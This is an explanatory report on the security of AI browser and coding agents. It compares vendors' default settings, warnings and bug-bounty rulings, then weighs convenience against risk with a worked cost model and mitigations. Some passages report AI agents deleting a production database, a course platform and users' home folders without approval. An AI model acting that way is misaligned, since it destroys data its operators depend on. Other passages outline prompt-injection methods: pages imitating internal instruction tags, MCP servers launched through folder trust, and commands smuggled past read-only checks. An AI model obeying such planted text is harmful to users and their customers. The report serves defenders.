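Between August 2025 and August 2026, Claude in Chrome went from a pilot with 1,000 users to a standard part of every paid Claude plan. Over that year, Anthropic changed both its advice to users and the extension's default settings.

### Claude in Chrome, from pilot to general release

When Anthropic announced the pilot, it wrote that "some vulnerabilities remain to be fixed" before a general release. Claude asked for confirmation before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying something or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial sites. Users could let Claude act with fewer confirmations only by choosing a mode that Anthropic called experimental.

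| Date | Available to | What changed | Advice in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Pilot begins | Start with trusted sites; avoid financial, legal and medical ones |
| November 24, 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks and work across several tabs | Added above the pilot's advice, which stayed |
| December 18, 2025 | Pro, Team and Enterprise as well | Link to Claude Code; site lists for administrators | Added above the pilot's advice, which stayed |
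| August 2026 | Every paid plan, as a finished product | Automatic approval, on unless the user turns it off | No list of sites to avoid; prompt injection "remains a moving target" |

Within a year, letting Claude act without asking went from an experimental option to the default. Claude now has an automatic check on its actions that was missing in the pilot, and Anthropic says its improved defenses made it confident enough to release the extension generally. The much lower failure rates in Anthropic's tests are a fair reason to relax some warnings.

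Lower attack success rates are a weaker reason to drop the advice about sensitive sites, because a successful attack can still steal just as much from a mailbox or a customer database. Anthropic now recommends the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals, and a separate announcement gives working through an inbox as an example. Anthropic's own staff had already used early versions to draft email replies. But a new user who reads only the general release announcement won't find the caution that the pilot's volunteers received.

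When Anthropic added the built-in browser to Claude Cowork the same month, it did warn that its safeguards "meaningfully reduce the risk but can't eliminate it" and recommended starting on trusted sites. On the Pro, Max and Team plans, however, the browser is on by default and opens by itself when a task involves a website, so people can use it without having read the warning. Individual subscribers who don't want the browser have to find the setting and turn it off. On Enterprise plans, an administrator has to turn it on, so a company with security staff can decide beforehand whether to allow it.

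### OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in February that a short list of features would carry the same warning label wherever they appeared. The main example is network access for Codex. On the settings screen for this feature, OpenAI explains what the setting changes, what risks it may introduce and when it is appropriate.

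The September 2026 version of OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* describes the labeled features as optional, early access and "outside of the standard representations and warranties", which means OpenAI doesn't make its usual contractual promises about them. OpenAI tells users to turn them on only if they understand and accept the additional risks.

A feature without the label can still be risky. OpenAI's May 2026 instructions for the Codex Chrome extension apply the label to two settings, one that lets Codex use websites without asking and one that gives it access to browsing history. They don't apply it to the extension itself, even though the extension lets Codex work in the user's signed-in Gmail or Salesforce account. Instead, OpenAI tells users to treat page content "as untrusted context" and to review a website before letting Codex continue. It also advises against sending secrets through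 browser tasks unless they are necessary and the user is there to review each prompt.

This advice fits the default settings fairly well, because Codex pauses for approval at each new website. But a user can usually judge only whether the site is reputable. They can't see text in one-point type, and when they approve a webmail site, they can't check the messages that will arrive later.

OpenAI hasn't said how safe a feature must become to lose its label. In February it said it would remove a label once security advances had "sufficiently mitigated" the risk for general use. By September it said it "may" do so once the risks were "reasonably mitigated", and neither version includes a failure rate.

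Users who want more protection can turn on Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI extended to personal ChatGPT accounts in June. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that a planted instruction can't send data out by opening a web address. But The Context's *OpenAI Ships Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports that the mode doesn't affect network access in Codex. OpenAI merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app in July, after that report, so a developer would need to check whether this is still true.

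### Google's warning at Antigravity's first launch

When Google released Antigravity in November 2025, the gap between its warning and its defaults was much wider. Google warned new users about data exfiltration, but its recommended setup, "Agent-assisted development", let the model decide when to ask for review. PromptArmor complained that many AI companies use such disclaimers instead of fixing the underlying problems.

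Google warned Antigravity users about the risk but didn't provide the obvious safeguard for MCP tools. Users could require manual approval for terminal commands, but Embrace The Red reported that they couldn't do so for MCP tool calls. They could only turn individual tools off or let the agent use them freely.

If a vendor's first-launch warning conflicts with its recommended settings, the settings better indicate how the vendor expects people to use the product. They apply to every session until somebody changes them, while a user sees the warning only once.

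### Known issues and intended behavior

The rules of a company's bug bounty show which problems it treats as flaws and which it regards as risks that users accept.

Google would not pay rewards for reports of data theft or code execution through Antigravity's browser agent, because it already knew about these problems and was working on fixes. This is a normal reason to refuse payment, since a company learns little from a second report of a known problem. According to Analytics Insight's *Google’s Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch*, Google also invited researchers to keep reporting bugs and promised to post updates publicly.

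Google's replies to individual researchers were less clear. The AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) reproduces a researcher's account of finding that a web page could imitate the special tags Antigravity used for its own internal instructions. The attack worked every time with the tags and less often without them. The researcher reported it on November 19. Google replied "Intended Behavior" the next day and linked to a known issue about a different method, leaking data through images.

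The researcher accepted that Google might want to treat all prompt injection as one underlying risk. But grouping reports this way can hide problems that can be fixed separately. Google can't make a model immune to planted text, but it could have removed the imitation tags from web pages before the model read them. It is also unclear what Google was working to fix if the behavior was intended.

The exclusion also affected how soon attackers could learn about the problems. Researchers normally give a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it, but PromptArmor skipped that step because Google had already said it knew about the risk.

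Google does pay for some flaws of this kind. It paid a reward for the flaw that defeated Antigravity's Secure Mode and patched it about seven weeks after Pillar Security reported it, according to CyberScoop. Google Cloud advertises up to $20,000 for verified breaches of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent. Google seems to treat bypassing a named protection as a vulnerability, but misleading an agent that has no such protection as a known risk. Under that rule, fewer flaws count as vulnerabilities in a product with fewer protections, however easy it is to attack.

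### GitHub and the user's choice

Adversa reported that one web page led GitHub's Copilot CLI to leak a file of passwords. GitHub declined the report on the grounds that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. GitHub's November 2026 bounty rules sum up the division of responsibility as "Copilot proposes; you decide." Under these rules, GitHub doesn't reward reports showing only that outside text can influence Copilot. A prompt injection may qualify if, for example, it exposes another customer's data or gets Copilot to act "without required user confirmation".

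Adversa used autopilot mode, so there were no confirmation prompts to bypass. GitHub's position is reasonable to the extent that the user knowingly gave up those prompts. But a user who agrees to let Copilot work unattended has not agreed to send passwords to a stranger.

GitHub (2026) says that Copilot CLI shows which model it used and that users can switch at any time, so Adversa was partly wrong to object that users who leave model selection on Auto can't see which model they get. But knowing which model ran doesn't help once the file is gone. GitHub also presents Auto as a way to get an efficient model and avoid usage limits, which gives users no reason to think the choice affects their security.

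An earlier case fits GitHub's principle less well. PromptArmor's malware attack of February 2026 worked outside autopilot mode, even though GitHub had promised in the Copilot CLI documentation that users would be prompted before any web access. A day after PromptArmor reported the attack, GitHub confirmed the finding but considered it "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk", according to PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware*.

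Eight days after that reply, a security advisory for a similar flaw appeared. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29783* (2026) describes how planted text could get a hidden command past the Copilot CLI check that decides which commands are read-only. PromptArmor's attack had bypassed the same safeguard in a different way. GitHub may have had a technical reason for treating the two differently, but it gave none in its reply to PromptArmor. PromptArmor's attack also seems to meet the condition about required confirmation in the November rules, although GitHub may have written that condition later.

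### What "I trust this folder" covers

Anthropic and Microsoft both rely on a developer's decision to trust a project folder. Microsoft cited that decision when it declined Forever's report that a local page in VS Code could read files anywhere on the disk. Anthropic cited it in response to a different problem, which Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes.

In that attack, a downloaded project contains an MCP server and a settings file that approves it. When the developer opens the project in Claude Code and accepts the trust prompt, the server starts immediately, without any action by the model. It can access everything the developer can.

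Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* reports a related attack. Anthropic told Immersive Labs that the behavior was "working as designed" because trusting a folder also covers the project's configuration. Anthropic sees what happens after the developer agrees as the result of that decision, and its fixes are consistent with this view. In October 2025, it patched a flaw that started MCP servers before the developer had answered the prompt, and in March 2026 it patched one that let a project skip the prompt.

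There are good arguments for this. Teams want shared settings to work without each person approving every item, and more prompts would add to the many that people already click through.

Adversa accepts Anthropic's division of responsibility but says that developers aren't told what they are agreeing to. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt warned that the project's MCP settings could run code, and it let the developer trust the folder with MCP turned off. Anthropic replaced this with "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a note that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". But the MCP servers can read files far outside the folder. Google's Gemini CLI lists the servers by name before they start, so a more informative prompt is possible.

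Claude Code already shows a stricter prompt when a project's settings try to turn off permission prompts. It is a red warning with "No, exit" selected by default, whereas the ordinary trust prompt has yes selected. When Claude Code runs as an automated job on a build server, no trust prompt appears, so no one makes the decision that Anthropic's argument relies on.

Administrators can block such servers on every company machine. In Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Polyakov of Adversa says that few do and the settings are hard to understand. Microsoft also presents protection as something for the customer to configure. It writes that agents can delete files by accident and points customers to a VS Code setting, "Terminal auto approve", that they can use to prevent this.

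The researchers' basic objection in these cases is that people can't take responsibility for risks they have no way of seeing. The vendors have a partial answer, because nobody can list the dangers of a web page before the agent reads it, and an agent that read only safe pages would be of little use. That justifies asking users to accept some risk, but not leaving out facts the software already has, such as which programs will start when the developer presses Enter.

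### Does automatic approval make people more productive?

When Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code, it claimed that Team and Enterprise customers who use the feature "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR, or pull request, is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review.

Automatic approval was optional when Anthropic collected this figure, so developers chose which group they were in. Those who turn on a new autonomous mode are probably more enthusiastic about agents and may already have been submitting more code. They may also work on projects with good automated tests, where it is safer to leave an agent unsupervised. Some may have turned the feature on because they had many small changes to make. Any of these could produce a gap even if automatic approval saved no time.

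Anthropic doesn't say how many people it compared, over what period, or whether it looked at the same people before and after they switched. Pull requests are also a rough measure of useful work. An agent can split one change into three, and more submissions mean more reviewing for colleagues. Removing constant interruptions probably has some effect, but the figure doesn't show how large.

Anthropic could get much better evidence fairly easily by turning on automatic approval for a random half of the remaining Enterprise customers a month before the rest and comparing the two halves.

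Anthropic's customer example from Gusto has a similar weakness. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included a blocked action, which Anthropic calls evidence that the check is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But in Anthropic's March test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. At that rate, a session with 26 tool calls has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block (1 − 0.996²⁶), if mistakes are independent. Some of Gusto's blocks probably did prevent harm, but mistaken blocks alone could produce the 10% figure.

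### What vendors disclose and what they leave out

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing unflattering numbers when users could act on them. It reported the 23.6% attack success rate in the announcement inviting people to join the Chrome pilot, and it reported that automatic approval missed 11% of dangerous commands in the post announcing it as the default. OpenAI's researchers have published a miss rate for Codex's Auto-review, and OpenAI acknowledges that neither it nor the rest of the industry has fully solved the problems behind its labels. Google at least gave Antigravity's early users a list of known issues that described what could go wrong.

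These disclosures mostly describe tests. Anthropic said it was running the pilot partly to learn how malicious content appears in real browsing, but none of the announcements in the table includes how many users encountered an attack or whether anyone lost data. Anthropic must have some of this information, because it says some of the attacks it uses for training come from real-world monitoring. Even a rough count of attacks per million sessions would help users judge their own risk, although it would miss undetected attacks.

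OpenAI labels network access for Codex as an elevated risk but gives no number, so a developer deciding whether to allow it can't tell from the label whether a typical attack works one time in ten or one time in 10,000.

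## How users and organisations weigh convenience against risk

A developer who gives a coding agent more access usually notices the benefit the same day, because the agent finishes a job the developer would otherwise have done by hand. The harm is much harder to notice. It is rare and may come months later, and a thief who copies a key leaves the original in place. Each week without a visible problem feels like evidence that the access is safe, even when the risk is high enough to matter to a whole company.

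The benefit and the harm can also fall on different people. If an agent leaks a customer database, the developer has still finished the task early, while the customers have to deal with the fraud.

### How people decide in practice

There is little good public evidence on why developers and security teams turn browser access on or leave it off. Surveys and usage data on permission prompts are narrower in scope, but they suggest that many people check the tools' actions less as they gain experience. This may be because nothing has gone wrong, though they may also have learned which jobs are safe to leave unsupervised.

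The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that gives programmers security advice, says that many developers run coding agents with automatic acceptance on. The agent then has the developer's full permissions and very little supervision. Some of these developers weighed the risk, but others probably just kept the default setting. Copilot's browser tools and Claude Cowork's built-in browser are on for many users who never chose them.

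Managers feel pressure both to adopt AI and to be careful with it. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, reported in November that miscalculating AI strategy and "AI-driven competitive displacement" were new entries in the top five emerging risks in its quarterly survey of companies. The second presumably means losing business to rivals that use AI better. The survey wasn't about coding agents, but it suggests why a security team that wants to wait may have trouble persuading the rest of the company.

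If the security team says no, some employees will use the tools anyway. Leland (2026) argues in *Why the Browser is Becoming Security's Front Line* that security teams already struggle to understand which tools are in use at their companies, and that unapproved AI makes this harder. Leland works for Island, which sells a browser for companies, so this is also a sales argument. But unapproved use can defeat a company's controls, as in Weizman's example of a personal Claude account on a work laptop.

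### What government agencies advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for hidden database commands, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far.

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, prefers to think of a language model as a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so an organisation should assume some attacks will succeed and limit what they can do. If it can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may not be suitable for the task.

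David C recommends that a model reading somebody's text have no more privileges than that person, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. In the example of the developer with the broken login page, the agent should have only the rights of a stranger on the internet while it reads a public forum about the cookie warning, with no access to the staging site or the terminal. This would stop most of the attacks on coding agents that start from a web page. But it would also stop the agent from reading a forum answer and then applying it, which is much of the reason for giving it a browser. Having one agent read the page and another write the code doesn't fully solve this, because the first agent's summary can pass on an instruction planted in the page.

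David C is also wary of filters that block known phrases, and advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

In May 2026, the NCSC and five other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Until standards mature, they advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. They also suggest that companies consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task before handing it to an agent.

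Taken literally, this advice rules out connecting an agent to a developer's everyday browser if the developer can open customer records or the company's cloud account. Few software companies are likely to be that strict, since developers routinely handle sensitive systems. But they can apply the advice to individual tasks, for example by letting an agent check a page layout with a test account, which is low-risk, but not change a payment setting on the live site.

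An invented case in the guidance shows how access granted for convenience can outlast the reason for it. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from the trusted agent. A developer creates the same kind of risk by connecting an agent to Chrome for an afternoon's debugging and leaving the connection on.

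The NCSC's advice became more specific in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency now tells organizations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or agent. It recommends blocking network connections by default where possible and using credentials that expire quickly. It also tells organizations to count logged-in sessions, not just passwords and keys, when assessing how much damage an agent could do. Giving an agent a signed-in browser is therefore one of the largest grants of access a developer can make, even though it involves no new password.

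The NCSC says formal guidance will replace its interim August advice. That advice builds on the December warning that if the model can't reliably tell instructions from data, something outside the model has to limit the damage. The agency advises against relying on written instructions to the agent, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. PocketOS had such instructions, but its agent still deleted the database.

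### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025, Gartner told companies to block AI browsers altogether. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner's reasons were that default settings put user experience ahead of security, hostile text can take over the agent, and a phishing site can trick the browser into giving up credentials. Gartner also worried that an agent could make mistakes without any attacker involved, such as ordering the wrong thing at the company's expense, and that employees might have the browser complete their security training for them.

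Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls the ban futile because the technology is already everywhere in companies. This is partly right, since a company can keep AI browsers off the computers it manages but can't easily stop employees from using them at home. But even an incomplete ban protects the managed computers, which probably hold most of the source code and keys.

A ban on AI browsers may not cover coding tools. According to Thurrott's *Gartner*, Gartner's definition includes a sidebar in which users can summarize or otherwise interact with the page they have open, and the products named in the coverage were Comet and Atlas. A company could block both and still have an agent-controlled browser on every developer's machine through VS Code, which is a code editor. A list of banned browsers is even less useful now that Atlas's browsing abilities are in ChatGPT and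 Codex. To follow Gartner's reasoning, a company would have to make rules about what software can do, such as acting in signed-in accounts, and apply them to its coding tools too.

Gartner doesn't appear to have withdrawn the advice in its report *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. The case for a complete block has weakened because newer models are much better at resisting instructions planted in the content they read, but Gartner's concerns about default settings and costly mistakes still apply.

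### An illustrative calculation

A company can try to compare the time saved with the expected loss. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the two attack success rates.

If 50 developers at a company each give an agent 10 browser tasks a day for 220 working days, the agent handles 110,000 tasks a year. If one task in 10,000 takes the agent to a hostile page, the company faces 11 attacks a year. The highest attack success rate Anthropic reported in August 2026 for its Chrome extension with full safeguards was 0.3%, which would mean about 0.03 breaches a year. The rate for Codex in the Trajectory Labs test was 5.83%, which would mean about 0.64. The two rates come from different tests, so they are used here as low and high values, not to compare the products.

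Suppose that a breach costs $500,000 on average and that each task saves two minutes of a developer's time, worth $100 an hour. The time saved is then worth about $367,000 a year. The expected loss depends on how common hostile pages are:

| Tasks that meet a hostile page | Encounters a year | Expected yearly loss at 0.3% | Expected yearly loss at 5.83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 | $1,650 | $32,000 |
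| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | $16,500 | $321,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 110 | $165,000 | $3.2 million |

The access is worth having in every row at the lower success rate. At the higher rate, it is easily worth having in the top row and barely worth having in the middle one, but in the bottom row the loss is almost nine times the benefit.

For a single task, access pays for itself when *h* × *s* × *L* is less than *v*, where *h* is the chance of meeting a hostile page, *s* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *L* is the average loss and *v* is the value of the time saved, here about $3.33. The company breaks even when about one task in 8,700 meets a hostile page if attacks succeed 5.83% of the time, or one in 450 if they succeed 0.3% of the time. The formula doesn't include the number of developers, so a small company can't assume that the trade-off is better for it than for a large one.

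Testers have measured *s*, although their results disagree, but nobody has a good measurement of *h*. Unit 42 found 531 domains with the same file of instructions for coding agents, but that count doesn't measure how often agents visit those sites. The rate must also vary with the work. An agent that opens only the company's own staging site will rarely read text written by outsiders, whereas one that sorts public bug reports reads it constantly. An attacker targeting a particular company can also post in its issue tracker instead of waiting for an agent to visit a hostile page. A company that doesn't know whether its rate is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 can use this calculation to support almost any conclusion.

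The calculation helps explain why personal experience is a poor guide to the risk. Each of the 50 developers runs 2,200 tasks a year and, at one hostile page per 10,000 tasks, would meet one about every four and a half years. Even at the higher success rate, a developer would expect to cause a breach about once in 78 years, while the company would expect one about every 19 months. Nearly all its developers could truthfully say that they had used the browser for years without trouble.

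An average loss of $500,000 can also be misleading, because it could mean that 99 breaches in 100 cost $100,000 and the other costs about $40 million. A company with 50 developers might absorb a $100,000 loss but not survive a $40 million one. In the middle row, at the higher success rate, the chance of the larger loss would be about one in 156 each year. A company that can't survive it has good reason to spend more on preventing it than the average loss alone would justify, just as homeowners buy fire insurance even though the insurer expects to make a profit.

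The example leaves out losses from the tool's overstepping and honest mistakes, which can happen without a hostile page, and it counts customers' losses only if the company has to pay for them. However, the $500,000 figure may be much too high for the 0.3% column, because Anthropic says the attacks that got through its full safeguards did only low-severity harm.

### Reducing the loss whatever the model does

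A company has much more control over the loss from a breach than over the number of hostile pages or the success rate, which depends mostly on the vendor. If it kept valuable accounts and data away from the agent, so that an average breach cost $20,000 instead of $500,000, the expected loss in the middle row at the higher success rate would fall from $321,000 to about $13,000. That is slightly better than cutting the success rate to 0.3%, and it doesn't depend on how well the model handles the next attack.

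The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says that companies using agents can apply established controls such as sandboxes, limited access rights and monitoring. They have a strong reason to do so, since OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* tells business customers that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome.

Developers can start with the tool's built-in browser, where the agent can test a page without touching their accounts as long as nobody has signed in or imported cookies. A hostile page then can't make the agent read the developer's email. But the agent also can't see anything behind a login, so eventually somebody has to sign in or do that part by hand. The project's code and any passwords in it are still exposed, and so are files elsewhere on the disk if the browser has a flaw like those in EMBRACE.

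Suppose only one task in ten needs the developer's own logins. Signed-in access then saves about $37,000 a year in the example, not $367,000, because the built-in browser could have handled the rest. At the higher success rate, the expected loss is still $321,000 if developers leave the signed-in browser connected for everything, but it falls to about $32,000 if they connect it only for the tasks that need it. Although these figures leave out the smaller losses possible in the built-in browser, they show why a company should compare each new level of access with the next safest option, not with having no agent at all.

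When an agent needs a login, the developer can create a separate Chrome profile that is signed in only to the staging site. This takes a few minutes, and the developer then has to keep two sets of windows apart. Google's auto-connect gives an agent everything in the profile it attaches to, so a profile with one login limits the agent to that login. With single sign-on, however, signing in to staging with a normal company account may also give the new profile access to the company's mail and cloud services. A separate profile also doesn't stop an agent with an unrestricted terminal from reading the everyday profile's files on the same disk.

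Test accounts with spending limits solve the single sign-on problem if they can open only the staging site. A thief who steals a test account's password gets only invented customer records, and the spending limit caps the bill if the thief starts renting servers. But somebody has to create the accounts and keep the test data realistic, and some bugs appear only with real data. Teams also often fill a test system with a copy of the live database, in which case the thief could get real customer records.

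The company has to check what each key can do. Crane thought the PocketOS token was for managing web domains, but it could delete databases. Short-lived credentials help because a thief who finds one the next day can't use it. But they can expire in the middle of a long job, and an attack that takes 28 seconds, like Adversa's, would succeed long before most of them expired.

A developer can restrict the agent to a short list of allowed sites. For the login repair, the agent needs the application on the developer's own machine, the staging site and perhaps the login library's manual. If only those are on the list, it can't open a hostile blog. This restriction suits testing much better than research, where the page with the answer isn't known in advance and the developer would have to approve one site after another.

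A short list of allowed sites is safer than a long one, mainly because strangers may be able to write or receive data on each site. Allowing GitHub means allowing anything people post there. Antigravity's default list included a public request-logging site, so the vendor's entries need checking too. Links and redirects may still take the browser to unlisted sites, as they can in Cursor.

A firewall or a proxy (a program that passes on approved traffic) outside the coding tool can apply a list of approved servers to everything the agent runs, including terminal commands and scripts, which a browser's site list doesn't cover. If the built-in browser runs behind the same limits, they would also stop a page that reads local files from sending them to an unapproved server. The limits have to include DNS lookups, because 0DIN's attack fetched its hidden command from a DNS record.

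Limiting an agent's network access to approved addresses is one of the more annoying measures at first. Package installations fail, the error messages rarely identify the cause, and somebody has to work out which addresses each tool needs. The limit also can't stop data from leaving through an approved service, so an agent allowed to comment on GitHub can post a password there.

A container runs programs with their own set of files, largely cut off from the rest of the computer. If an agent inside one tries to delete the home folder, as happened to some users of GPT-5.6 Sol, it deletes only the container's disposable home folder. The developer has to build and update the container, and some work, such as testing a Mac application, may not be possible inside it. Anything the developer connects to the container is still exposed, including the project and any keys copied in for convenience.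 A container with an open network connection can also leak whatever it holds.

Sandboxes for coding agents have repeatedly had flaws that let code or the agent escape. The NCSC warns that agents may find such weaknesses on their own. For the riskiest work, a separate computer or a rented virtual machine with no valuable data on it is safer than a container on the developer's laptop.

All these measures fail if a busy developer can turn them off. An administrator can disable signed-in browser access for the whole company, or set a site list that individual users can't loosen. People with a good reason for an exception then have to wait, and if they wait too long, some will switch to a personal account that the administrator can't control. A quick way to request access may therefore improve security more than a stricter rule.

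Settings also go out of date when vendors add capabilities, as Anthropic did when it connected Claude in Chrome to Claude Code. The joint guidance recommends expanding an agent's access in stages and withdrawing it after failures, so someone at the company has to review the settings when the product changes as well as when the company buys it.

Logs can help a company discover a theft sooner and identify which keys to replace, though they don't prevent the theft. David C points out that attackers usually need several tries to get an attack right, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early warning. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, which lets an investigator tell the agent's actions from the developer's. This is hard to do in a signed-in browser, where the agent uses the developer's own session.

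Somebody has to read the logs or set up useful alerts. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* notes that agents can act faster than people can review. Detailed logs can also contain passwords and private messages, which makes them worth stealing. The joint guidance advises against letting agents write to their own logs, because they might erase the evidence.

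For the login page, a sensible arrangement would be to use the built-in browser for local testing and a test account in a separate profile for the staging site. Setup takes perhaps half an hour the first time and very little after that. The agent could still write bad code, and a hostile page could still be used to steal the project if the network were open. But the browser would not have access to the developer's mail, the customer records or the cloud account.

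### What DataTalks.Club decided

Alexey Grigorev's account of the DataTalks.Club outage involves cloud commands rather than a browser, but it shows the same kind of trade-off between convenience and risk, before and after a loss. Grigorev saved $5 to $10 a month by running two websites on shared infrastructure. That saving was certain and appeared on every bill, while the danger of mixing the two projects wasn't visible until Claude deleted the course platform.

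The shared setup saved at most $120 a year. If a day-long outage cost a small organization $10,000 (an invented figure), the setup would have been worth it only if it raised the yearly chance of such an outage by less than 1.2 percentage points. Grigorev doesn't describe making such an estimate beforehand, and few people would for so small a saving.

After the outage, Grigorev accepted the extra time it takes to review every Terraform plan by hand, since a mistake could destroy the platform. The new independent backups may matter more than the manual review, because Grigorev had read Claude's explanation for using the "destroy" command before it ran and found it sensible.
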